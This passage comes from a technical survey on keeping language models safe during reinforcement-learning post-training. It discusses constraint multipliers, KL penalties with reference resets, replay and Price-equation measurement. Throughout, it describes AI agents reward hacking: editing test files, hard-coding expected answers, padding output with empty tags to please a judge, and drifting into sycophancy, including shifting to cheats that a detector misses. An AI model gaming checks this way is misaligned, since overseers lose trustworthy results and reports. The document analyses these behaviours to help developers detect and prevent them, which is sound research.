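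*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports multipliers that behaved well, although its method involves no reinforcement learning. The paper studies steering vectors, which developers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and which can also make the model more likely to answer harmful requests. The method removes one learned direction from the vector. It optimizes for safety while limiting both the loss of intended steering and the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

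The published curves average three behaviours on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model initially refused harmless requests more often than the limit allowed, and a rising multiplier corrected this over about 150 steps. The multiplier for the steering effect first fell because the method easily met that limit, then rose when further gains in safety began to weaken the steering. Both multipliers levelled off once the method approximately met both limits.

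Removing the limits made the model refuse many more harmless requests. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model steered toward one behaviour, the full method left the refusal rate on harmless requests 1.8 points below that of the unsteered model. Without the limit on refusals, the rate was 13.2 points above the unsteered model's, and without either limit it was 50.4 points above. Harmful requests succeeded slightly less often in these two versions than with the full method, so both would have looked better on the safety score alone.

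This was an easier problem than a long reinforcement-learning run, because the method learned a single direction against fixed target responses. In reinforcement learning, the program measures violations from the policy's attempts, which keep changing as the policy does. Even so, Li and Kasneci tuned the multipliers' step sizes separately for each model, from 0.025 to 0.25.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

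Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for dropping the adjustable multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps λ fixed and applies the penalty only to the part of the cost above the limit:

maximize R − λ · max(C − d, 0)

This differs from an ordinary penalty, which applies to every violation. In the log-odds model with a gap of 1 and a limit of 2%, the reward raises the violation rate to 2%, and any λ above 1 stops it there. The full penalty applies as soon as the measured rate crosses the limit, so there is no lag. But the developer must again know how large the reward gap can get, which an adjustable multiplier was meant to make unnecessary.

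Pandit and colleagues state a theorem for rewards between −R_max and R_max. If λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit, and its cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. This holds because a policy that obeys the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy's penalty cannot exceed the extra reward it earns.

The stated bound is too small by a factor of two if rewards can be negative, because the extra reward from violating the constraint can then be as large as 2R_max. Suppose compliance has a reward of −1 and no cost, a violation has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit is zero. For ε = 0.6, the theorem requires a λ of about 1.67. A violation still gains 2 − 1.67 = 0.33 over compliance, so the best policy always violates, and its cost is 1 instead of at most 0.6. The theorem holds if rewards cannot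 be negative or if λ is at least 2R_max/ε.

The corrected bound can be far larger than necessary, since a λ just above 1 is enough in the log-odds model. Pandit and colleagues train with a moderate λ chosen by trial instead of using the bound, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the models they trained.

Pandit and colleagues are partly right to criticize Lagrangian methods for guaranteeing the limit only on average over training, since the cycles described above show that a run can meet the limit on average and still repeatedly break it. But their comparison is uneven, because the theorem for CS-RLHF describes the exact optimal policy, not the policy at the end of a real run. A Lagrangian method that settles at its own optimum also meets the limit. The limit in CS-RLHF is also an average, as they acknowledge. It applies to the expected cost over all prompts and responses, so it does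 not protect every response.

Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, a cost model classified 106 of CS-RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. CS-RLHF had trained against that same cost model, so the human comparison is better evidence.

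Neither result isolates the effect of the fixed penalty, because CS-RLHF also replaced the model that scores harm, and that change may matter more. Of 1,000 responses by Safe RLHF, its own cost model marked only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Pandit and colleagues found that this cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals. Giving safe responses would be an almost impossible way to meet a limit based on its labels, whichever algorithm enforced it.

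### What a limit controls

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give many unsafe responses. In the GAPO comparison, 31.7% of Safe RLHF's responses were harmful, but very harmless responses offset them and brought the average harm score to −1.83, well below the limit of zero. A developer who cares how often violations happen should limit that rate instead. Setting separate limits for different kinds of task would also stop many easy prompts from diluting violations on the hard ones.

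Even a limit on the right quantity restricts only the behavior that the detector recognizes. Suppose the agent can fake a pass by editing the test file, which the detector flags, or by hard-coding the expected answers, which it does not. Both earn a reward of 1. The multiplier penalizes editing, so training shifts the policy toward hard-coding. Once hard-coding is common, editing earns no more reward than hard-coding does, so the flagged rate stays below 2% even as the multiplier falls toward zero.

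The training log can show a low violation rate and a falling multiplier whether or not the agent has learned to repair the bugs honestly. The developer therefore has to inspect successful attempts with a test that was not used to set the penalty.

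## Manage the pull toward the starting model over a long run

Unlike a limit on violations, a KL penalty does not need a violation detector. It has the best long-run record of any safety regularizer, but that record is of stable training and higher task scores. Whether the penalty keeps a policy safe depends on how the reference model behaves, how much reward a violation earns and how often the developers update the reference model.

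### What the penalty preserves

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the reference model contributes fluent language and a tendency to follow instructions and give reasonable responses when developers train on human preferences. The penalty for moving away from that model also keeps the policy close to the responses on which developers trained the reward model, where its scores are most reliable.

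The penalty for moving away from the reference model protects safe behaviour in the same way as everything else that model does. It rules out a response only if the reference model gives that response a probability of exactly zero. Language models almost never do that, so a large enough reward can make almost any response common.

### A run that stalled against its reference model

The clearest long-run case is *Scaling Up RL*, in which NVIDIA researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. The KL coefficient β was 0.0001.

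When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy to keep the KL term from dominating the loss. They also cleared the optimizer's stored averages. In the cleanest comparison, extending the first run unchanged led to a sharp drop in scores on competitive programming problems, while scores kept improving in the second run, which used a reset and otherwise the same settings. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

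According to the researchers, the pull toward the reference model kept growing and outweighed the reward gradient until they moved the reference model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same explanation for the stall and reports that it begins after a few hundred steps.

A β of 0.0001 may not hold back a violation. By the earlier formula for raw rewards, a violation that earned only 0.001 more than compliance would rise from 1% to 99.6% of attempts under an exact KL penalty, and to 90% under the k3 loss, the estimator the paper gives. A weak penalty can stall a run late in training because the reward gradient is small by then, with little reward left to gain, while the KL gradient adds up small contributions from every token. A newly discovered cheat would produce a much larger reward gradient.

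The paper's explanation of the stall also has gaps. Because the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, the reward part of the loss stays close to zero even when its gradient is large. The KL term can therefore make up most of the loss without making up most of the update, and the paper doesn't report the gradient norms that would show whether it did. The paper also describes stalls that coincided with a sudden jump in KL divergence, which suggests that the policy was moving rapidly away from the reference model rather than being held close to it. Each reset also cleared the optimizer state, so outdated optimizer averages could have contributed to the stalls.

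Other developers reset the reference model on a schedule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a reinforcement-learning run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with β at 0.001, in which the latest policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps. A schedule is simpler to run, but it replaces the reference model even if no one has checked the new one.

### What repeated resets allow

A reset leaves the policy as it is and changes only the point from which the penalty measures distance. If each stage runs until it settles, the log-odds of a violation end up Δ/β above that stage's reference, and this endpoint becomes the reference for the next stage. After k stages,

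z_k = z₀ + kΔ/β

The permitted shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of stages. The table applies this to a violation that earns 1 extra unit of reward, with β = 0.5 and a starting rate of 1%. It also gives the KL divergence at the end of each stage, measured from that stage's reference and from the original model.

| Stage | Violation rate | KL from latest reference | KL from original model |
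|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

Without resets, the rate would stay at 7% however long the run lasted. If the developer uses resets, keeping the rate within a 5% limit requires a β of about 0.61 times the number of planned stages, or almost 5 for eight full stages. A penalty that strong would probably prevent the learning that the resets were meant to allow.

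Stopping each stage early delays the rise in violations but does not prevent it. Suppose the developer resets the reference every 53 time units in the earlier log-odds model, long before the first stage settles. The violation rates at the first four resets are then about 1.8%, 5%, 28% and 74%. At the first reset, the policy looks almost as safe as the original. A developer who reset the reference after every update would have no KL penalty, because each update would start with the policy equal to the reference.

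Resets also make violations harder to undo. Suppose the developer discovers the problem after the third stage and adds a reliable penalty of 2 per violation, so that each violation now has a net reward of −1. A KL penalty measured from the original model would help the correction, and the violation rate would settle at 0.14%. A KL penalty measured from the third-stage policy would resist the correction, and the rate would fall only from 80% to 36%. The developer can avoid this by restoring the original reference before adding the new penalty.

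All these figures come from the toy model with raw rewards and a constant reward gap. A real run may never get close to the endpoint of a stage, and nobody appears to have measured a violation rate across successive resets.

### Flatter optima and more accurate rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets do more than loosen the penalty. They start from the premise that a reward model only approximates what people want. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a sharp jump in the reward model's score between them must be a mistake. A policy at a flat optimum, where small changes barely affect the score, is less likely to be exploiting such a mistake.

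The argument for resets depends on their timing. In each stage of the runs, the reward gradient grew and then shrank, mostly after the reward had stopped rising. As the gradient shrank, the policy moved into a flatter region where the reward model scored its responses more accurately. The next stage started from that region, with a penalty that kept the policy near where the scores were reliable.

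Ackermann and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on summaries of Reddit posts. A small reward model supplied the training reward, and a stronger "gold" reward model served as the ground truth. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary. Both methods used tuned values of β.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
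|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The paper derives the same arithmetic as above in another form, showing that k full stages at β have the same optimum as one run at β/k. Loosening alone does not explain the benefit of resets, because using a smaller β from the start worked less well. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar scores from the training reward model, as the derivation predicts, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β in steps, dividing it by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third and so on, beat a constant β but still did worse than resets.

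The advantage was less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Resets beat the ordinary KL penalty by half a point on the smallest of three Qwen models, but lost by half a point on the middle one and by 3.6 points on the largest.

These results are compatible with the table of violation rates. The equal training scores roughly confirm the arithmetic, since they show that resets allow about as much pursuit of the reward as a weaker penalty would. Resets improved the outcome because, on this task, the reward model's errors seem to have been sharp peaks that a gradual approach could avoid. A violation that reliably earns a high reward is not a sharp peak. For example, editing the test file always earns a reward of 1, and so do most small variations on the edit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat optimum that is wrong, though they did not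 observe this.

The same caution applies to their main proposal, gradient regularization, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward gradient. The program estimates the new penalty's gradient by moving the parameters slightly along the reward gradient and recomputing the reward gradient there. In the log-odds model, the reward gradient is zero at violation rates of both 0% and 100%, so the new penalty is zero both for an agent that never cheats and for one that always does.

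### Why some runs drop the penalty and others collapse without it

DAPO and other projects that removed the KL penalty did so mostly because it held back reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* replies that this argument applies mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning and therefore must change a lot during training. Its own starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning. When the researchers trained it without the penalty, the variety of its outputs collapsed early. A penalty with a β of 0.0001 reduced this loss, as did a change to GRPO's clipping rule, taken from DAPO, that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The penalty was thus one of several ways to keep training stable.

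Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, found more need for the penalty. They used GRPO to train vision-language models to answer questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Without a KL penalty, training easily collapsed, as shown in their plot of the reward for following the required answer format. A β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this, though they suggest the effect may be specific to this kind of problem.

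Their models still hacked the reward with the penalty in place, so a coefficient that prevents collapse can evidently be far too small to prevent hacking. When a model was asked to describe what it saw before answering, it sometimes wrote the description tags with nothing between them. When the researchers added a reward for length, it sometimes padded its responses with extra empty tags.

A toy experiment shows how much the KL penalty can affect stability. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained a two-layer transformer to reverse short sequences of symbols, rewarding only perfect answers. On seven-symbol sequences, GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5% with the KL penalty and 66.6% without it. On eight-symbol sequences, the error rates were 27.6% and 92.5%.

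Kaddour also proposes a method that anchors each update to the policy that produced the current batch instead of to the starting model. It reached 6.9% error on seven symbols, and removing the anchor consistently made the results worse. This kind of anchor limits how far one update can go, but it moves with the policy, so it doesn't keep the policy near the starting model. Training can therefore be stable while a safe habit disappears over thousands of updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that runs without any regularizer get their stability from clipping, filtering out uninformative prompts and the way they normalize rewards. None of these methods uses the original model as a reference either.

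The kind of reward matters at least as much as the kind of model. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, once with rewards from a program that checked the answers and once with rewards from a language model of the same size. The table shows the true accuracy on held-out problems after training.

| Regularizer | Reward from answer check | Reward from model judge |
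|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With the answer check, dropping the KL penalty did no harm. With the judge, the model trained without the penalty learned to get high scores by adding stray brackets and invented tags, and it almost stopped solving the problems. But the penalty did not fully prevent this. In the same experiment on a model a third of the size, true accuracy after training with the judge was 20.7% without the penalty and only 24.2% with it.

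A developer can have good reason to drop the KL penalty when the reward is hard to fake, but dropping it is risky for a coding agent that can edit its own tests. A program computes that agent's reward, but the agent can change what the program checks.

Another argument for doing without the penalty is that reinforcement learning tends to stay near the starting model anyway. The RLHF Book's lecture on regularization explains that a policy learning from its own samples is biased toward solutions with a small KL divergence from that model. But without the penalty, nothing in the objective enforces this tendency. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that when the penalty's weight β is 0, the objective doesn't refer to the base model, which leaves training open to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training.

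### Replaying past successes

A developer can also preserve behaviour by training on it again. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies how reinforcement learning can destroy abilities even when the set of training problems never changes. As the policy changes, it samples different responses and gets a learning signal from different problems. It can therefore lose a solution it once had, and the reward cannot restore a solution that the policy no longer samples.

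They first isolated this effect with supervised fine-tuning. They collected successful responses from reinforcement-learning runs, then trained one fresh copy of the starting model on them in their original order and another on the same responses shuffled. The copy trained in the original order forgot more in all six settings.

Their measure of forgetting is useful for safety too. For each prompt, it subtracts the current success rate from the best rate any checkpoint has reached so far. The unrecovered loss is the average of these differences over all prompts. The attained gain is the average of the best rate minus the starting rate, and the net improvement is the gain minus the loss. An overall score can therefore rise while the model gets worse on many prompts.

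In their reinforcement-learning runs, Shen and colleagues stored the policy's correct responses and, at each update, added a supervised loss with a weight of 0.1 on a sample of them. They sampled prompts more often if the policy had recently done badly on them. The table gives two of the eight settings. Coverage is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Setting | Training | Accuracy | Coverage | Unrecovered loss |
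|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | Before training | 23.7% | 77.3% | |
| | Without replay | 34.4% | 68.8% | 17.5 points |
| | With replay | 41.3% | 75.5% | 4.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | Before training | 23.8% | 80.8% | |
| | Without replay | 60.5% | 69.8% | 9.1 points |
| | With replay | 59.6% | 77.9% | 6.6 points |

Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of the eight settings and raised coverage in all eight. The exception was a number puzzle, where the model trained without replay stopped learning early and so had little to forget.

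The comparison with the KL penalty used coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. In mathematics, both coefficients limited learning and still allowed more forgetting than replay did. In coding, where the starting model already had high coverage, the stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited the gains. At high learning rates, the penalty did not consistently prevent collapse, whereas replay stayed stable. Shen and colleagues explain that a fixed reference model can preserve only what it already does, so it does not protect solutions the policy learns during the run.

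Most safe habits, such as refusing a harmful request or leaving the tests unchanged, are already present in the starting model, so a strong KL penalty may preserve them as it preserved coverage in the coding case. Replay should have its clearest advantage for safe behaviour that the agent learns during the run, such as honestly repairing a kind of bug it could not fix before.

#### Would replay keep a policy safe?

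No one appears to have run the same experiment on safe behaviour. The closest reinforcement-learning method comes from Sun and colleagues, who mix a pool of harmful prompts with reasoning problems and favour prompts on which the model scores badly. But their policy has to produce new safe responses and earn a reward for them, whereas a stored safe response would provide a gradient even if the policy no longer produced any. Shen's agents in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* also had no stored examples and learned compliance from a penalty on new violations. In supervised fine-tuning, SafeInstr's added safety examples gave less protection as the share of harmful data grew.

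The log-odds model shows that the weight of the replay loss would matter. If every stored response is compliant, the loss pulls the log-odds of a violation down at a rate of λp, while the reward pushes them up at p(1 − p)Δ. These balance when

1 − p = λ/Δ

With Δ = 1 and the study's weight of 0.1, the violation rate would settle at 90%. A weight of 0.95 would hold it at 5%, and a weight of 1 or more would drive it toward zero. The weight of 0.1 worked in the experiments because replay and reward both favoured correct answers. A replay loss that opposes the reward needs a weight about as large as the reward gap to keep violations rare.

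The choice of which responses to store matters even more. Shen and colleagues stored whatever the verifier accepted. If an agent can edit its tests, that rule would also save faked passes, and the replay loss would preserve the cheating. The program needs a separate safety check before it stores a response, and developers should inspect a sample of the stored responses, because a missed violation can be replayed many times as a training example.

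### What to log

Most programs log the KL divergence from the latest reference, which returns to zero at every reset. In the table of stages, this divergence falls from 0.42 to 0.12 in the fourth stage, as if the policy were stabilizing, while the violation rate reaches 97%. A developer who resets should keep the original model and also measure the divergence from it, at least at each checkpoint. This takes one extra pass of the original model over a sample of responses. Because changes in phrasing can dominate the total, the developer should log the divergence separately for safety-relevant prompts and, where possible, for the tokens at which the agent decides what to do.

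Each reset needs its own safety test. A reset doesn't change the policy, so one evaluation at that point covers both the policy and its new reference. The developer should compare the score with the original model's, not only with the score at the previous reset, since several small declines can add up to a large one. A second evaluation partway through the next stage shows whether the policy has started to move now that the pull toward the old reference is gone. If the policy fails the test at the reset, an earlier checkpoint that passed is a better reference.

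Unrecovered loss can identify prompts on which the policy used to be safe, but sampling noise inflates it. Suppose the policy behaves safely in exactly 80% of attempts at a prompt throughout the run, and the developer samples 100 attempts at each of ten checkpoints. The best of the ten measured rates will be about six points above the true rate, so the safety rate will seem to have fallen by about six points when it hasn't changed. Shen and colleagues reduce this error by using half of the attempts to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its rate.

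The length of the reward gradient is also worth recording. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a model as judge, it rose as reward hacking began, so it could serve as an early warning. However, a short gradient does not show that the model is safe.

A developer who needs to reset the reference model for capability could keep a second KL penalty toward the original model on safety-relevant prompts only. The total shift in log-odds on those prompts could then never exceed Δ divided by the second penalty's coefficient, however many times the main reference was reset. This bound follows from the balance condition, but no one has tested it in a long run. The penalty would protect other prompts only as far as the safe behaviour carries over to them.

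## Measure whether training selects for or against safe behaviour

Penalties, projections and replay all act on gradients, but developers want to know whether unsafe responses are becoming more common. They can learn much of this from the responses already sampled for each update. If unsafe responses get higher advantages than safe responses to the same prompts, the update tends to make them more probable. Checking this requires labelling each response as safe or unsafe, but no extra gradients, and the result reflects both the coefficient and the reward normalization.

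### The selection rule

Let s(y) be 1 if response y is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, so the unsafe rate p is the average of s over the policy's responses. Suppose an update multiplies each response's probability by 1 + ηA(y), where A(y) is the response's advantage and η is the learning rate. Because the average advantage is zero, the new probabilities still add up to 1. The unsafe rate changes by

Δp = Σ π(y)(1 + ηA(y))s(y) − Σ π(y)s(y) = η Σ π(y)A(y)s(y) = η · Cov(A, s)

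A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and the second term is zero here because the average advantage is zero.

Suppose 20% of responses are unsafe and earn 0.7 on average, against 0.5 for safe ones. The mean reward is 0.54, so an unsafe response has an average advantage of 0.16. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032, and the unsafe rate rises by 0.032η per step. A penalty of 0.3 on unsafe responses lowers their average reward to 0.4 and the overall mean to 0.48. Their advantage becomes −0.08, and the unsafe rate falls by 0.016η per step.

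With raw rewards, the same arithmetic gives the penalty at which selection changes direction:

λ = Cov(R, s) / Var(s) = 0.032 / 0.16 = 0.2

This is the same reward gap, which the developer can now read from the logs. If the detector is imperfect, the covariance between its flags and the true labels replaces Var(s).

The η in the rule is an effective learning rate, which differs from the one set in the optimizer. In the log-odds model used earlier, a plain gradient step with optimizer learning rate η multiplies probabilities by 1 + ηp(1 − p)A, so the effective rate is 0.16η when the unsafe rate p is 20% and 0.01η when it is 1%. A developer can estimate the effective rate by dividing a measured change in p by the covariance. Without that estimate, the covariance shows whether p should rise or fall, but not how quickly.

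### Estimating selection from the logs

The estimate is the average of A × s over a batch, where A is the advantage the program actually applied. GRPO subtracts a group mean that includes the response itself, which shrinks the estimate to (G − 1)/G of its value, a reduction of one eighth for groups of eight. Multiplying by G/(G − 1) corrects this if the program doesn't also divide by the standard deviation.

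Pooling raw rewards across prompts can give the covariance between reward and unsafe behaviour the wrong sign. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and running a destructive command adds 0.1 to the average reward on both. On easy prompts, safe attempts average 0.9 and 10% of attempts are unsafe. On hard prompts, safe attempts average 0.1 and 50% are unsafe. The pooled covariance is −0.059 because unsafe attempts are concentrated where rewards are low. The average covariance within prompts, which drives training, is +0.017.

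One batch is rarely enough to show whether training selects for or against safe behaviour. In the example with 20% unsafe responses, if each reward is 0 or 1 before any penalty, an estimate from 128 independent responses has a standard error of about 0.017. That is as large as the effect of −0.016 under the penalty, so the developer could not tell whether the penalty was working. About 1,000 responses reduce the standard error to 0.006.

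Developers should also label behaviours that the penalty doesn't target. Suppose 20% of attempts edit the test file and 10% hard-code the expected answers, and both always earn a reward of 1. The rest are honest and earn 0.4 on average. The covariance between hard-coding and reward is then 0.042. Subtracting a penalty of 1 from the reward for edits makes the covariance for edits negative, at −0.076, but raises the covariance for hard-coding to 0.062, because the penalty lowers the average reward that training compares each attempt with. A developer who labels both behaviours can see that the penalty strengthens selection for hard-coding before the flagged rate has fallen.

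If the policy never samples a behaviour, the estimated covariance between that behaviour and reward is zero, whatever reward the behaviour would earn. A violation that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, so the log should record such a zero as missing data. Writing a few violating attempts by hand and scoring them would show the difference in reward between violating and compliant attempts, but not when the policy will start to produce violations.

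### The Price equation

The selection rule assumes a formula for how an update changes probabilities, which the Price equation replaces with a measurement. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for a model in training, where the population is the set of prompts and responses.

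Let ω(y) be a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average of ω under the old policy is 1. If s is the trait score before the update and s′ the score after it, the average trait changes by

E[ωs′] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω(s′ − s)]

where E is an average over the old policy's responses. The covariance, called the selection term, is the part of the change that comes from shifting probability between responses. Setting ω to 1 + ηA turns it into the selection rule. The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the score of the same response.

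For a trait that depends only on the text, the transmission term is zero, since a response that edits the test file does so whichever checkpoint produced it. The term is no longer zero if the developer retrains the detector during the run or measures the trait in the model's internal activations, which training can change. Using the same detector throughout the run lets the developer measure selection and transmission separately.

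To estimate the selection term, the program samples responses to held-out prompts from one checkpoint, computes each response's probability under that checkpoint and the next, and takes the covariance between the ratio of those probabilities and the trait score. The ratio reflects everything that acted on the policy between the two checkpoints, including a KL loss, a supervised loss, the optimizer's rescaling and any carry-over from other prompts. But Soubki and colleagues note that the estimate can only explain a change, not predict one, because it requires the next checkpoint.

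### Traits that spread with the reward

Soubki and colleagues use the equation to study what they call trait hitchhiking, in which a trait becomes more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. They compare it with Dmitry Belyaev's experiment on silver foxes. He bred the foxes only for tameness, but they also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

A toy policy shows the effect in isolation. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Some actions also had a label that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the label became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

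In their main test on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was correct in 10% to 90% of prompts, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it and when the user suggested a different wrong answer.

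After 100 updates, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in one of the three runs where suggestions were correct 50% of the time, and in two of the three runs at each of 75% and 90%. The effect stayed near zero at 10% and 25%, and in the runs without suggestions. For each setting, the summed Price estimates, averaged over the three runs, came within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means copying every suggestion.

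That close match is a weaker test of the theory than it looks, because the equation is an identity for a fixed trait. The experiment tests only whether a manageable number of samples can estimate the equation's terms. The reward also directly favours copying, as it does other shortcuts, because copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time earns more than guessing among four options. The result still matters for safety, because training produced the unwanted habit even though the answer check was correct.

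The run at 50% is the most instructive because a model that copies every suggestion earns about 0.5 there, whereas the models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of questions correctly. The model probably kept copying because, once all eight responses to a question copied the same suggestion, GRPO had no signal favouring arithmetic.

Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model while it trained on school mathematics problems for 20 updates. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate components. Before training, five features correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively and five had almost no correlation. The positive ones generally strengthened and the negative ones weakened, but they levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving.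 A feature's initial correlation can therefore show which way it will change without showing how much.

The Price estimates had a 0.98 correlation with the individual changes. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. They acknowledge that this may be impractical in a real training run.

For the Price estimates on the arithmetic model, Soubki and colleagues sampled 2,048 responses at each update, 16 times as many as the update itself used. Those responses had at most 56 tokens, whereas a coding agent's attempt can have thousands, and its ratio ω is a product over all of them. If the logarithm of ω is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of ω is also about 0.1. If the logarithm's standard deviation is 2, that of ω is about 7, and a handful of responses can determine the estimate. Long attempts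 therefore require closely spaced checkpoints.

### Starting conditions and early luck

Geodesic's toy models help explain why runs with the same reward can end up favouring different actions. The policy has one parameter per action, and an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. Each training step changes the parameter by the action's advantage times its current probability. If two actions earn the same highest reward, the more probable one's parameter increases more, and the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing until the policy no longer takes any worse action.

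Chance in the first few steps can give one of two equally likely actions the same kind of lead. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced this effect in the simulations.

These dynamics can make the simple selection rule get even the direction of change wrong. Suppose 80% of attempts edit the test file and pass, 10% repair the bug honestly and pass, and 10% fail. Honest repair earns a reward of 1 against a mean of 0.9, so its covariance with the advantage is +0.01 and the rule predicts that it will spread. In Geodesic's model, the parameter for editing rises by 0.08η, the one for honest repair rises by only 0.01η, and the one for failure falls by 0.09η. The probability-weighted average change is +0.056η. Because the parameter for honest repair rises by less than this average, the rate of honest repair drops by about 0.005η. The Price estimate would have the correct sign, because it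 measures how the probabilities actually changed.

How closely a language model follows either picture is an open question, and Geodesic says that its results do not prove that the same effects occur in large models. Some evidence suggests that the starting mix matters. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and that improving a strategy sometimes contributes less than choosing between strategies. An agent could therefore learn to fix easy bugs honestly and edit the tests for hard ones while its overall violation rate barely changed. Computing the covariance separately for each kind of task would reveal this split.

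Responses within the same strategy also compete with each other. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations in which a response becomes more common within its strategy when its advantage exceeds the strategy's average. Training could therefore narrow the agent's honest repairs to a few familiar ones even if the share of honest attempts stayed the same.

#### The same behaviour for different reasons

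Behaviour in training may not reveal what the policy will do elsewhere. Geodesic modelled a policy with three patterns of reasoning, one ineffective, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns led to identical behaviour on the training task but different behaviour outside it. Three simulated runs, which differed only in how common each pattern was at the start, looked the same throughout training. Only the policy that began with more aligned than misaligned reasoning behaved well outside the training task.

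The two patterns produced the same actions and earned the same rewards, so no covariance computed from the training responses could have distinguished those runs. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, therefore recommends being clear about whether a training method targets a model's actions or its motivations. A developer can extend the measurement by choosing held-out prompts on which the two patterns would lead to different actions, such as a task with an audit log that the agent could alter unnoticed. The Price estimate works on such prompts even if training never uses them.

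### Why varied training can favour general habits

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about which traits will spread with quantities that people can compare and test. One such argument is that varied training favours general habits, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* explores this argument in a toy model.

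The selection rule gives a reason to expect this. Dividing Δp by p(1 − p) shows that each update shifts a behaviour's log-odds by η times its reward gap. The log-odds of a trick that works in one environment change only when the policy trains there, while those of a general habit change at every update, provided that what the policy learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. The table compares the rates of the two behaviours after 1,000 updates with η = 0.01, each starting at 1%. The local trick's rate is for its own environment.

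| Behaviour | Reward gap | All updates in one environment | Updates spread over ten environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local trick | 1 | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| General habit | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |

Variety suppresses the trick here but not the general habit. That is good if the habit is careful checking, but bad if it is working out what the grader wants.

The same arithmetic applies to a penalty that covers only part of the training. Suppose the policy has the same unsafe habit in ten environments, with the rates and rewards of the first example, and the penalty of 0.3 applies in only one of them. The average covariance is 0.9 × 0.032 − 0.1 × 0.016 = 0.027, almost as high as the 0.032 with no penalty. The penalty in that one environment would have to exceed 2 to offset the other nine.

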